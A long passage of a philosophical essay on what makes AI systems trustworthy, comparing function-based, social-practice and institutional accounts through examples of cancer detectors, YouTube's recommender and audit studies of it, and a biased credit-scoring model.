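This example, with invented numbers, illustrates how much the choice of function matters. Suppose a hospital has scans of 1,000 tumours, 900 common and 100 rare. Detector A was designed to find only the rare tumours, and Detector B to find both kinds.

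| Invented results | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Common tumours found, out of 900 | 0 | 855 (95%) |
| Rare tumours found, out of 100 | 95 (95%) | 60 (60%) |
| All tumours found, out of 1,000 | 95 (9.5%) | 915 (91.5%) |
| Success at what its designers intended | 95% | 91.5% |

If the design plans set the standard, A comes out slightly ahead. By the standard of the job that keeps such detectors in use, A succeeds 9.5% of the time and B 91.5%. This is the ranking that Simion and Kelp want, and it agrees with what most doctors would presumably say about the two. (The figures are evidence of how strong each detector's disposition is, not the disposition itself, since another thousand scans would give slightly different results.)

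The example also shows why the task must be defined carefully. A program that flagged every scan would find all 1,000 tumours but be useless, so the task must include leaving healthy scans unflagged. Carter notes that developers train detectors to do both.

B isn't more trustworthy for every task. A is much better at finding rare tumours, so a clinic that sees only patients with suspected rare cancers would have good reason to prefer it. A hospital could also run both and find at least 950 of the tumours. If a context required a detector to find 80% of common tumours and 80% of rare ones, neither would count as trustworthy, even though B finds over 90% of the total. Breadth and depth matter here because a single overall score would hide B's weakness on rare tumours.

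A's maker might object that A is a good detector of rare tumours rather than a bad cancer detector, just as a butter knife isn't a bad steak knife. If rare-tumour detectors are an established kind, and earlier ones lasted because they found rare tumours, the maker seems to be right on this account. But if a maker could create a kind just by giving it a narrow name, every design flaw could become part of a new kind's function. Simion and Kelp therefore need kinds to depend on how people have made and used such things, not on what a maker calls them.

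### From functions to the list

On this account, the only reason to list a property as making a system trustworthy is that having it is part of being disposed to meet the obligations that come from the system's functions. For a cancer detector, accuracy qualifies easily. So does resistance to attack, because someone who can tamper with the scans can make the detector miss tumours. Running on wind power doesn't qualify, because it doesn't help detectors find more tumours and isn't why hospitals use them. The account therefore agrees with the radiologist who trusted the coal-powered X-ray program as much as the wind-powered one.

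Privacy is harder for Simion and Kelp to explain, because a detector that copied every scan to a public website would still find as many tumours. They could reply that hospitals would soon stop using such a detector, so keeping scans private is part of why the detectors still in use have survived. They may well be right, but if hospitals had never noticed the leaks, privacy would not have helped any detector survive, and it is odd to think that the leaking detector would then have met all its obligations to patients.

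Simion and Kelp themselves use explainability as an example of how the list should vary. They think credit-scoring systems should explain their decisions, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why in order to improve their score. They think diagnostic systems often don't need to, because explanations are meant to produce understanding, and patients can gain little or no understanding of a complicated diagnosis, however much explanation they get.

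The conclusion about credit is attractive, but it isn't clear that it follows from the credit scorer's function. Lenders use credit scorers to predict who will repay. A scorer that predicted repayment well and explained nothing could stay in use for decades, and rejected applicants would still need to know why they were rejected. Their need is a good reason to want explanations, but it isn't part of the history that gives the scorer its function.

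A law could make explaining part of a scoring program's function. Suppose two countries use the same program, but only one requires lenders to give reasons for every rejection. In that country, scorers that can't supply reasons disappear from the market, so explaining becomes part of why the others survive. On the function account, the program has an obligation to be explainable there and perhaps none in the other country, although rejected applicants in both know equally little about why they were rejected. People who think all applicants deserve an explanation will want a different source for this obligation.

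The argument about diagnosis depends on who receives the explanation. Simion and Kelp mention patients, but doctors also use detectors, and they can understand a good deal. If detector A showed which features of a scan it had checked for, a radiologist might notice that it never checked for signs of common tumours. Patients can sometimes follow a simple explanation too, such as a mark on the scan and a sentence about why that shadow is suspicious. And a credit model with thousands of variables may be as hard to follow as any diagnosis. Simion and Kelp are probably right that the need for explanations varies, but it seems to depend on what a particular person could do with one, which the system's function only partly determines.

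### Going beyond one's obligations

The account also implies that only obligations matter to trustworthiness, which Choi denies in *The Trustworthiness of AI*. Suppose two devices are equally disposed to give drivers directions, but only one has an obligation to do so. Choi thinks the device without the obligation is at least as trustworthy for giving directions, and probably more so, because it does something good that it didn't have to do. Philosophers call such acts *supererogatory*.

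Choi considers a reply from Kelp and Simion's earlier work. They think Ann's habit of buying coffee at the same shop has nothing to do with trustworthiness because, as with John's sandwiches, nobody has a right to feel betrayed if it stops. If betrayal is a good indicator of what matters to trustworthiness, supererogatory acts don't matter, because nobody has a right to feel betrayed when someone does only their duty.

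Choi answers that betrayal isn't a good indicator. Rich people may be obliged to give to the poor simply because it is right, without any particular poor person having a claim on their money. A rich person who gives nothing then breaks that obligation, but the poor have no grounds for feeling betrayed. Betrayal seems to require that someone owed the act to the person who feels betrayed. This is a good point against the indicator, but it shows only that people can break some obligations without betraying anyone. It gives no positive reason to think that going beyond one's obligations adds to trustworthiness.

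Kelp and Simion give two replies. One is that many philosophers think we have a special kind of obligation to perform supererogatory acts, one that others can't enforce or that we're permitted to ignore. On that view, anyone disposed to do more is also disposed to meet more obligations, so the account gives the result Choi wants.

Kelp and Simion's other reply is an example in which two nurseries have identical records, except that one gives each child a sticker at the end of the week. Parents may reasonably prefer that nursery, but it isn't more trustworthy. If the difference is instead that one nursery serves more fruit, that nursery may seem more trustworthy, but Kelp and Simion say this is because nurseries have an obligation, beyond what the law requires, to feed children healthily. If it serves far too much fruit, it no longer seems more trustworthy.

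The sticker example is a weak test of the idea because a sticker is worth so little. Suppose instead that one nursery's staff stay late, unpaid, whenever a parent's train breaks down. This matters a great deal to parents, and many would call the nursery more trustworthy because of it. But perhaps they think that people who do so much more than their duty are very unlikely to do less than it. In that case, the extra work is evidence that the nursery is trustworthy in looking after children, but doesn't make it more trustworthy.

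A machine may also prove reliable at a task nobody designed it for. Suppose doctors notice that a lung cancer detector also reliably picks up early heart disease. On Kelp and Simion's account, it is reliable for finding heart disease but not yet trustworthy for it. If hospitals start to keep the detector partly for this reason, it gains the function of finding heart disease and the obligation that comes with it. Choi similarly suggests that an artificial general intelligence could gain new functions as it interacts with its surroundings, and today's general-purpose models already do many things their makers never planned. So the disagreement is about the period before a new use becomes established. In that period, it seems reasonable to say that doctors can rely on the detector to find heart disease, but that it wouldn't be failing at its job if it missed a case.

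### Does a function create an obligation?

Choi's other objection is more serious. Suppose a bioengineer creates a woman whose mind is set on guiding drivers all her life, and she has survived because she is good at it. Guiding drivers is what she was designed for and the reason she still exists, yet she has no obligation to do it. A satnav's design and history are similar, so it is unclear why they should give the satnav an obligation.

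This woman would still be free to take up gardening if she came from a long line of engineered navigators who all survived in the same way. That version of the example meets the objection that she has no etiological function because she is the first of her kind and such functions come from earlier members.

Choi looks for a way to derive an obligation from the function. If a satnav had a goal of navigating well, it would be rational for it to navigate, but that wouldn't mean it had an obligation to. One could borrow Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence, and add that a satnav can do this only by working, but this doesn't explain why it must protect its existence. Replying that it has an obligation to benefit people because its makers programmed it to assumes that functions create obligations, which is what the argument had to prove. One might also say that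 a satnav becomes virtuous by fully exercising its abilities, but Simion and Kelp can't use this answer because they doubt that machines have virtues.

In their reply, Kelp and Simion correct Choi's statement of their view. They think a satnav is obliged to fulfil its function only in normal conditions, so the satnav that nobody installed breached no obligation. The clarification is sensible, but it doesn't help with the navigator. In a working car with a lost driver, she is in normal conditions for navigating, and she may still refuse.

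A better answer is that she, unlike a satnav, has a life of her own. Her interests and her right to choose override any standards that come from her origins. A satnav has no competing interests, so we can judge it by its function alone. Carter similarly argues that machines needn't have the kind of psychology from which many human obligations arise. If we accept that AI systems have etiological functions that set norms, we should accept that the systems have obligations in this limited sense.

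But it may be too limited. Eaton, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, says that a norm in this sense is just a measure from which a thing can depart, with no moral content. *Honesty and Its Limits* (November 2026), which connects honesty with trust instead of mere reliance, therefore doubts that a tool can have the kind of commitments and obligations that would make it trustworthy. One of its examples is a "Scientist AI" like the one the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed, which would only output probabilities. On this view, such a system can be reliable in the way that a calculator is, but can't be honest or dishonest.

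Product warranties support the same conclusion. Artiga mentions in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that many warranties cover only damage that occurs in proper use, which shows that the law distinguishes what a product is for from what else people do with it. When a product fails in proper use, the seller has to repair it or refund the buyer. We can tell from the detector's function what it ought to do, and the hospital that bought detector A can fairly complain that it doesn't do it, but only the company owes the hospital anything.

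### The first detector of its kind

Etiological functions depend on history, and the first cancer detector had no predecessors. Artiga thinks any good theory must allow the first artefact of a new kind to have a function. Gideon Sundback's first zip already had the function of joining two edges of cloth, and a prototype that jammed would have had it too. A theory that relied only on history would have to deny that either had this function.

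Simion and Kelp can derive the first detector's obligations from its design function, but this brings back the original problem. If the first detector couldn't recognise common tumours and its designers had planned it that way, it would meet all its obligations. Years later, when other companies' detectors had a history of finding such tumours, the same program would have become untrustworthy even though its code hadn't changed. This change isn't absurd in itself, since a doctor who stopped learning in 1950 would also be less trustworthy today than they were then, but the first detector's patients needed it to find common tumours from the start.

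Perhaps hardly anything is the first of its kind. Eaton argues that even famous inventions modify existing things. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, but about twenty years earlier a French inventor had built a machine that could record sounds, though not play them back. Similarly, the first detector could inherit the function of finding tumours from older ways of examining scans. The phonograph also shows that functions change, because it soon became a machine for playing music at home, which Edison hadn't intended. This reply works well for detectors, but less well for a system that does something no earlier tool did.

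A system might also get its history from training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares the training of a language model to natural selection. On this view, training keeps the internal settings that reduce the model's errors, so those settings have the function of doing whatever reduced the errors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more tentative about whether this is the relevant kind of selection, but notes that on some theories learning is enough. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes one such theory, Nicholas Shea's, in which feedback can set a standard of success for a single system as evolution does for a species. A detector that learned from thousands of labelled scans would then have a function before any hospital used it.

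This gives the first detector a history, but not necessarily the right one. If its developers trained it only on rare tumours, feedback reinforced finding rare tumours, so its function from training has the same gap as the design. Training can also go wrong unintentionally. If the people who labelled the scans made systematic mistakes, the detector learned to reproduce those mistakes along with the correct labels.

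Artiga's own theory may do better here. On this theory, an artefact has a function in the central sense when people intend it to have a certain effect *and* people have reproduced things of its type because of that effect. Either condition alone is enough for a less central case. Users' intentions count as well as designers', as long as they have some control over the object. So if a hospital uses the first detector to look for all tumours, the detector has that function, whatever its designers wanted. The disadvantage is that users can have foolish intentions. If someone fed lottery tickets to the detector to pick winners, it would have that function too, and nobody would think less of it for failing.

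Finally, a system could have neither a designer nor a history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person created by a freak accident. No process selected Swampman's heart for pumping blood, so it seems to have no etiological function. Data corruption on a hard drive could in principle produce an exact copy of detector B in the same way. The copy would find the same 915 tumours, but on Simion and Kelp's account it would have no obligations and so couldn't yet be trustworthy. They could accept this and say that doctors would be lucky to find something so reliable. Anyone who thinks a patient has equal reason to trust B and its accidental copy will conclude that trustworthiness depends on what a system can do now, not on where it came from.

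### Function accounts and the four tests

The function account has a clear rule for what goes on the list, and a company can't shorten the list by promising less, as it can under a commitment account. Its weakness is that the rule sometimes gives the wrong reason for including an item. Patients' scans should stay private because patients have a claim to privacy, whether or not privacy ever helped a detector to survive.

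It also predicts where the list will vary, because the properties that matter for a certain kind of system are those required by whatever has kept that kind in use. The prediction is only as definite as the description of the system's function, as we saw with the detector that ignored slow-growing tumours.

The account separates trustworthiness from reliability by distinguishing what a thing is for from what else it does. The computer that runs a detector might warm a basement so dependably that staff dry their coats there. If it runs cooler after an upgrade, they will be disappointed, but it hasn't failed at anything it ought to do. Within the detector's proper job, however, B is more trustworthy than A by exactly as much as it is more reliable at finding tumours. People who accept a motive account will think this leaves out what trust adds to reliance, but Simion and Kelp can answer that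 in a machine's case there is nothing more to add.

The account avoids circularity because it explains functions by benefit and survival, without mentioning trust. A soothing interface might keep a poor detector on the market by making doctors trust it, but soothing them would be part of the detector's function only if it benefited someone. A system's function therefore depends on whose benefit counts, since a system such as a video recommender can survive by benefiting its owner at its users' expense.

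## A video recommender that works against its viewers

When a YouTube video ends, another one starts unless the viewer has switched off autoplay. A recommender system, a program that predicts what each viewer will watch, picks the next video. YouTube said in 2018 that about 70% of viewing time came from recommendations. The longer people watch, the more advertisements YouTube can show them, so its engineers built the system to favour videos that keep people watching. *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* (Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx, 2023) explains that they chose predicted watch time over predicted clicks partly because selecting for clicks favours videos with misleading titles.

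On the function account, this recommender's obligations come from its function. That function seems to be keeping people watching, because its designers intended that and such systems have survived because they do it well. The account therefore seems to imply that the recommender is trustworthy even if it keeps people watching by showing them gripping but false conspiracy theories. The philosophers Carter and Rune Nyrup raised this problem in 2023.

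### What audits of YouTube found

Carter supports the example with *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, a study co-written with Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues. The researchers used a program to imitate a viewer who lets the recommender decide what to watch. In August and September 2019, they ran searches on six topics, with five search terms for each. The program took the first five results of each search, then the top five recommendations from each of those, and so on to five levels, for up to 3,905 videos per search term (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). Three people then rated the 100 most-recommended videos on each topic.

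Of the videos still available, 47.5% were conspiratorial for searches on "gurus" such as Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro, compared with 11.5% for natural foods and 3% for tiny houses. But the team counted any video that claimed powerful forces were trying to influence its topic, so even a sober documentary about tobacco lobbying could qualify. The team also had no neutral baseline and used only one account, which had no viewing history. Alfano and colleagues concluded only that recommendations *could* lead people from harmless topics to conspiracy theories. Carter later went slightly further, saying that YouTube recommended such videos disproportionately, given what people had searched for.

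YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer videos of this kind. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, analysed more than 8 million recommendations from about a thousand news and information channels over 15 months. By their estimate, the conspiratorial share peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% in June 2019. When they gave more weight to recommendations from popular videos, the share rose again after that, and by early 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the announcement.

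Neither team could see what the system recommended to real people. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. They looked for "rabbit holes", in which someone follows a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. These made up 0.01% of video visits and involved 3% of participants. People who already subscribed to at least one "alternative" channel accounted for 92.9% of views of such channels. Chen and colleagues treat their count of rabbit holes as a lower bound, and note that the most susceptible viewers may have become radicalised before 2019.

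Someone who chooses conspiracy videos gets recommended more of them. In May 2021, Schellingerhout and colleagues had five automated accounts watch 15 ordinary videos each, while 15 other accounts watched mainly conspiracy videos. The homepages of those 15 accounts then recommended 3.8 to 6.3 times as many conspiracy videos as the homepages of the other five. The ratio was highest for accounts that chose what to watch from their own homepages. When the 15 accounts switched to ordinary videos, the effect was harder to reverse than it had been to create.

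But a viewer who keeps choosing such videos might have found just as many without the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the system's influence from the viewer's. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched far-right news. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then continued with what the person had actually watched, while the others followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion. The team defined the person's preference as

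$$\text{preference} = \text{partisanship of the person's videos} - \text{partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos}$$

The average was positive under all three rules, so people's own choices were more partisan than the recommendations. The gap was widest for the most partisan viewers. This is good evidence about partisan news, but the study didn't measure conspiracy theories separately.

More recent findings are mixed but give little support to the idea that the system radicalises ordinary viewers. In a 2021–22 audit, researchers at UC Davis found that right-leaning users got more recommendations from channels that share extremist content and conspiracy theories. *MythTriage* (2025), a study of myths about opioid addiction, found that videos supporting the myths made up 4.9% of first-level recommendations but only 0.3% by the fifth level. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and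 Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) found mild echo chambers, mainly due to users' own behaviour, and no evidence that recommendations lead people to increasingly extreme content.

Browsing on other websites may also have a small effect on YouTube's recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) reports preliminary results from 100 automated browsers. Visiting articles on other sites made the recommendations more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but only when the browser allowed tracking.

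The recommender probably promoted a fair number of conspiracy videos in 2018 and 2019. Since then, it seems mostly to have offered more of them to people who were already choosing to watch them. Carter's argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because it requires only that a recommender could do its job perfectly while working against its viewers.

A recommender could also work against its viewers without showing them conspiracy theories. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube and Meta had harmed a child. The jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed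 in July. If the jury was right, a service can harm people by being good at keeping them watching.

### Carter's dilemma

Carter asks which functions create the obligations that matter to trustworthiness. If all of them did, a recommender that always kept people watching would be maximally trustworthy, whatever it showed them. Carter thinks this result is unacceptable for any account meant to distinguish trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones.

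Another option is to count only *representational* functions, meaning functions of representing the world accurately. A cancer detector has one, because its output should match what is in the scan. Keeping people watching would then not count towards the recommender's trustworthiness, but the work many useful systems do wouldn't count towards theirs either. Carter's main example is AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs to solve competition problems. Its code has to work, but it doesn't have to describe anything accurately. Carter says something similar about ChatGPT in early 2023, arguing that its developers had optimised it for fluent conversation even where fluency conflicted with accuracy. On this account, neither AlphaCode nor the recommender could be trustworthy, and Carter doesn't see how the account could distinguish the two.

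This option may not even exclude the recommender. To keep someone watching, the system predicts how long they will watch each video, and those predictions can be accurate or inaccurate. If accurate predictions help explain why such systems have survived, the recommender has a representational function too, and could fulfil it perfectly while filling a homepage with conspiracy theories. Carter could answer that the predictions are only a means of keeping people watching. But a detector's accuracy is also a means to an end, treating patients. The difference between the two systems seems to lie in those ends.

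### When a tool serves someone else

According to Nyrup, proper function and trustworthiness go together only when an artefact serves the person who needs to trust it. With a knife, that person is usually its user, so a knife that works properly is also one its user can trust. A recommender stays in use by making money for the company that runs it, and what makes money can be bad for viewers. Nyrup also mentions programs that identify vulnerable people to target with gambling advertisements. Such a program may fulfil its function perfectly, but this gives the people it targets no reason to trust it.

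Simion and Kelp might try to add the viewers' interests to the recommender's functions, and Nyrup considers two ways to do this. The first appeals to designers who want to avoid harm. Suppose one recommender's designers wanted it to keep people watching and to reduce political polarisation, but it reduces polarisation only slightly and so fails at one of its functions. Another recommender's designers wanted only to keep people watching, and it does that perfectly. The second recommender would be more trustworthy, even though the first does viewers some good.

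The second way appeals to history. Perhaps people are more willing to accept recommenders that don't polarise them, so avoiding polarisation is part of why recommenders survive. Nyrup doubts this, because few people worried about such harms until recently. Nyrup also thinks the argument is circular. An account of trustworthiness should explain when a system is a good candidate for trust. If a feature counts towards trustworthiness because it makes people more willing to trust the system, the account uses people's trust to explain what deserves trust.

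The charge of circularity seems too strong. If viewers left YouTube because its videos had misled them about their health, we could explain why they left without mentioning trust. But Nyrup's further point is harder to answer. A recommender might survive because people believe it is unbiased, whether or not it is. Seeming unbiased would then count towards its trustworthiness.

Simion and Kelp could instead count only benefits to the people a system acts on. But some artefacts rightly serve other people. Speed cameras have survived almost entirely because they protect other people on the road, not because they benefit the drivers they photograph. We can't tell from an artefact's history whose benefit should count.

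### The trustworthy gang member

Kelp and Simion reply by accepting the result that Carter thought unacceptable, but say it is less surprising than it sounds. A recommender with the strongest possible disposition to keep people watching is maximally trustworthy *for keeping people watching*. It isn't trustworthy for preventing belief in conspiracy theories or for doing what is morally right, because it has no such functions and so no obligations to do these things.

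A critic might still ask whether the recommender is trustworthy overall. Kelp and Simion distinguish "George is a trustworthy babysitter", which names a role, from "George is trustworthy", which doesn't. They read "trustworthy AI" as naming a role, and point out that someone can be trustworthy in a terrible role. If a gang leader orders a killing, a member's disposition to carry it out swiftly counts towards being a trustworthy gang member, even though the killing is morally abhorrent.

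They agree that if the recommender promotes conspiracy theories, we have a moral reason to use it with caution, change it or stop using it. But they think such moral norms govern people's use of the system and don't affect how trustworthy it is. The Los Angeles verdict fits this view, since the jury held the companies liable for their design choices.

Kelp and Simion seem right about trustworthiness for a task. An engineer at YouTube could sensibly say that the company can trust a new version of the recommender to keep people watching. But the comparison with the gang member works less well for the system as a whole. The gang member also has obligations outside the gang, such as not to kill, and breaking them makes the member untrustworthy overall, like a professional thief who always delivers the stolen goods. On Kelp and Simion's account, the recommender has only the obligations its functions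 create, so if it meets all of them, nothing could make it untrustworthy overall.

They could reply that artefacts are never trustworthy or untrustworthy overall, only for a task or as things of a certain kind. That would be consistent, and people rarely call a knife untrustworthy without having some use in mind. But calling something "trustworthy AI" would then tell us very little. We know roughly what babysitters and gang members do, whereas "AI" covers systems that do things as different as reading X-rays and recommending videos.

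The example also leaves out who is doing the trusting. The head of the gang can trust the member to carry out the killing, but the intended victim has no reason to trust the member. Similarly, YouTube wants to trust the recommender to keep people watching, while viewers want to trust it to find videos worth their time. On Kelp and Simion's account, a viewer who complains that it doesn't find such videos seems like someone who complains that a car can't cross a river. But the viewer's complaint is better, because YouTube offers the system's choices as recommendations.

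### Obligations from social practices

Nyrup keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but proposes that a system's obligations come instead from the norms that should govern its role in a *social practice*, which is a learned pattern of behaviour that lets people coordinate and hold one another accountable. In the practice of medical diagnosis, for example, telling someone that their biopsy came back positive counts as a diagnosis only if the right person says it in the right setting. An AI system takes part in the practice if it performs such an action itself or contributes to what the human participants do.

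The norms that should govern the system's role are, roughly, those that would best help the practice serve its purpose, given how the system changes what other people do. Diagnosis helps to decide who gets treatment, but in modern Western medicine it also supports patients' autonomy, because people need to understand what is wrong with them to consent to treatment and plan their lives. A diagnostic program may not need to explain anything as long as doctors understand the patient's condition and can explain it. But doctors might come to leave so much to the program that they lose this understanding, and the norms would then require the program to provide explanations.

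This gives a better reason for explainability than the function account does, because it appeals to what patients need, whether or not explaining things has ever helped a diagnostic program survive. It also implies that a program can become less trustworthy when only the staff around it have changed, which makes sense if patients now depend on the program for something the staff used to provide.

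Kelp and Simion doubt that the proposal helps with the recommender. They say the recommender's social function is to recommend watchable content, which it could do perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Nyrup acknowledges that some practices serve unjust ends, and tentatively suggests defining social practices as patterns that benefit everyone or let people hold one another appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion answer that the recommender might then not be taking part in a social practice at all. In that case, Nyrup's account would give it no obligations to break.

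A defender of Nyrup could say that the practice has been described too narrowly. People recommended things long before YouTube existed. We expect a bookseller who recommends a book to think it is worth reading, and a bookseller who secretly chose whatever would keep us in the shop longest would be breaking a norm. If the recommender has taken over the bookseller's role, it fails an obligation to its viewers. But it has also taken over the role of a television scheduler, whose job was always to stop people from changing channel. Nyrup's sketch doesn't specify which practice sets the standard. The function account had a similar problem, because it was unclear whether a detector's function was to find tumours or to help patients.

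Kelp and Simion also consider a stronger version, in which moral norms govern social practices and apply to the AI systems that take part in them. The recommender would then be untrustworthy. But many artefacts have taken over human roles, such as the machines that replaced factory workers, and Kelp and Simion find it implausible that moral norms apply to those machines.

This objection is weaker than it looks. Kelp and Simion already think that a detector ought to find tumours, and they don't infer that it deserves blame when it misses one. In the same limited sense, a bottling machine ought not to crush the fingers of the person working next to it. Nyrup's account doesn't require us to hold the machine morally responsible, which would be strange. But the example does show that Nyrup needs to explain which of a worker's obligations also apply to a machine. For instance, a worker's obligation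 to be honest about their hours has no obvious equivalent for a bottling machine.

### What policymakers mean by "trustworthy"

Nyrup suspects that people who write about AI design and governance often use "trustworthy" in a moral sense, meaning that they want people to trust AI systems when, and only when, doing so would be morally good. The EU's guidelines support this reading, since they count being ethical as part of being trustworthy. They also require that people can make informed decisions, so a recommender that kept people watching by deceiving them would violate the guidelines because of how it did its job. The AI Act's phrase "trustworthy and ethically sound" supports the reading less clearly, since lawmakers may have seen these as two separate qualities.

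The task-relative sense therefore leaves out whether a task is worth doing and what harm it does to the people affected, both of which the EU's guidelines include. Kelp and Simion could say that the guidelines combine two questions, whether a system does its job and whether anyone should give it that job. Separating these is useful because an engineer who tests a recommender mainly needs to answer the first, while a regulator who might restrict it also needs to answer the second. But if the EU's list is partly an answer to the second question, their account can't provide the whole rationale they wanted for the list.

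The moral sense also has a difficulty, at least if it depends on whether it would be good for people to trust the system. Suppose people will ignore flood warnings unless they trust a certain mediocre app. It might then be good for them to trust it, but that doesn't make the app better or more deserving of trust.

A narrower condition would avoid this problem. We could say that a system is trustworthy to a person for a task only if doing the task well doesn't require working against that person's interests. This would exclude the gambling program for the people it targets, and the recommender for viewers it can keep watching only by misleading them. It wouldn't exclude the coal-powered X-ray program, which a radiologist could still trust.

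However, the condition wouldn't protect everyone the EU's guidelines cover. If a parent refuses a measles vaccine for their child because of a recommended video, another child at the same school might catch the disease. The recommender would have contributed to harming this second child, who may never have used YouTube or trusted it with anything.

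## A biased credit score and accounts based on institutions

When people apply for a loan, the lender usually chooses the program that scores them, typically to predict who will repay. Nyrup points out that such a program can be accurate on average but perform poorly for a minority. Sometimes the easiest way to raise overall accuracy is to learn the majority's patterns very closely and treat the minority's as noise. This can happen even when the training data are accurate and representative, and under some conditions developers can't improve the program for the minority without making it less accurate overall.

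Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 95% of them from the majority, and can choose between two models. The numbers in the table are invented. A model is right about an applicant if it correctly predicts whether they would repay.

| Invented results | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the majority, out of 9,500 | 8,740 (92%) | 8,550 (90%) |
| Right about the minority, out of 500 | 350 (70%) | 440 (88%) |
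| Right overall, out of 10,000 | 9,090 (90.9%) | 8,990 (89.9%) |

The overall figures are averages weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{Model 1: } 0.95 \times 0.92 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.909$$

$$\text{Model 2: } 0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.88 = 0.899$$

A lender that selects for overall accuracy will pick model 1. It makes 190 fewer mistakes about the majority than model 2 and 90 more about the minority, so it gets 100 more predictions right overall. But a minority applicant has a 30% chance of a wrong score under model 1, compared with 12% under model 2.

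The choice also depends on the share of applicants who are from the minority. If it were more than 10%, model 2 would have the higher overall accuracy and the same lender would pick it. It is hard to see why an applicant's claim to a careful assessment should depend on how many similar people apply.

On the function account, model 1 seems to fulfil its function, since credit scorers stay in use by predicting repayment well overall. Kelp and Simion could add that lenders have moral reasons not to use model 1. As with explanations, a law could make fairness part of the scorer's function, but minority applicants in a country without that law would have the same complaint. Institutional accounts try to explain this complaint by what the lender owes its applicants.

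(Model 2 isn't certain to be fair either. Its 60 mistakes about the minority could all be wrongful rejections, while most of its mistakes about the majority could be loans to people who won't repay.)

### Between full agents and mere tools

Purves and colleagues think that existing accounts of trustworthy AI face a dilemma. On what they call agential accounts, only full agents can be trustworthy, so talk of trustworthy AI is nonsense and neither of the lender's models could be trustworthy. On reliability accounts, AI can be trustworthy, but only because trustworthiness is treated as mere reliability. A simple reliability account would make model 1 the more trustworthy model because it is right more often.

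To avoid both results, Purves and colleagues change what we assess. They argue, citing definitions from bodies such as NIST, that current AI is a complex system spread across a larger institution. In the lender's case, the system would include the people who choose the model and set the cut-off score, the loan officers, and whoever handles complaints. An organisation like this falls somewhere between a mere tool and a full moral agent.

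They also limit the account to *qualification problems*, in which someone has to decide whether a person qualifies for a benefit, such as a loan, or a harm, such as a prison sentence. In 2013, a Wisconsin court convicted Eric Loomis of eluding the police. The judge consulted COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, objecting that the program's method was a trade secret, but he lost.

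Purves and colleagues think that only systems that inform such decisions can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. One possible reason is that the person under review has claims, such as a claim to equal consideration, that the decision-maker can respect or ignore. But passengers in a self-driving car also have claims, including a claim not to be killed because the manufacturer skipped a test. Restricting trustworthiness to systems that inform such decisions seems too narrow, because it would exclude the car and the video recommender. Someone could reject this restriction and keep the rest of the account.

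The rest consists of three conditions. A trustworthy AI system is competent at its task, responds to the morally relevant facts of the setting where people use it, and provides public evidence of both.

### Institutions that respond by design

The three conditions build on Purves and Davis's account of institutions in *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. Purves and Davis start from the two parts of Karen Jones's definition, which are competence and treating other people's dependence as a reason to act. An institution can be competent, but it is unclear whether a court or a bank can treat anything as a reason.

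Purves and Davis therefore replace this part of the definition. On their account, an institution is responsive if its designers have successfully arranged its procedures and incentives so that its staff do what people are counting on them to do. They call this being responsive by design.

The Rampart scandal implicated as many as 70 officers of the Los Angeles Police Department in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers and selling it. The department's own inquiry found that supervision was too weak to make officers follow its policies. Purves and Davis think this weakness would have made the department less competent as an institution even if no officer had taken advantage of it. A strong internal affairs division can make a department more trustworthy without changing any officer's motives.

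This departs from Jones, who thought that people who behave well only from fear of punishment aren't trustworthy. An officer who is honest only because internal affairs might be watching would still be untrustworthy as a person, but the department can be trustworthy partly because of that fear. This is because somebody set up internal affairs to protect the citizens who depend on the police.

Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argued that citizens can't reasonably trust institutions because they don't know the staff well enough to judge their motives. Purves and Davis reply that people commonly talk about trusting or distrusting the police, medicine and the media, despite knowing little about the motives of anyone who works there. If someone still objects to the word, they are willing to call the property "quasi-trustworthiness". This concession matters little for their purposes,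 because they mainly want to know whether courts and police have legitimate authority, but it would matter more in a theory of what trustworthiness is.

Purves and colleagues also draw on Margaret Urban Walker's idea of *default trust*. In a review of Walker's book *Moral Repair*, Wilburn (2007) describes this as a level of security that people usually take for granted because of their community's institutions and practices. *Trust in Future IT Environments* quotes Walker as saying that people feel relatively safe in such a community because they believe they know "what to expect and from whom to expect it". A loan applicant can trust a bank in this way without having met anyone who works there.

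On Walker's view, this trust links reliance with responsibility, so it is more than a prediction. Minority applicants who had only learned to expect bad scores wouldn't count as trusting the lender.

### Reasons for fairness, accountability and transparency

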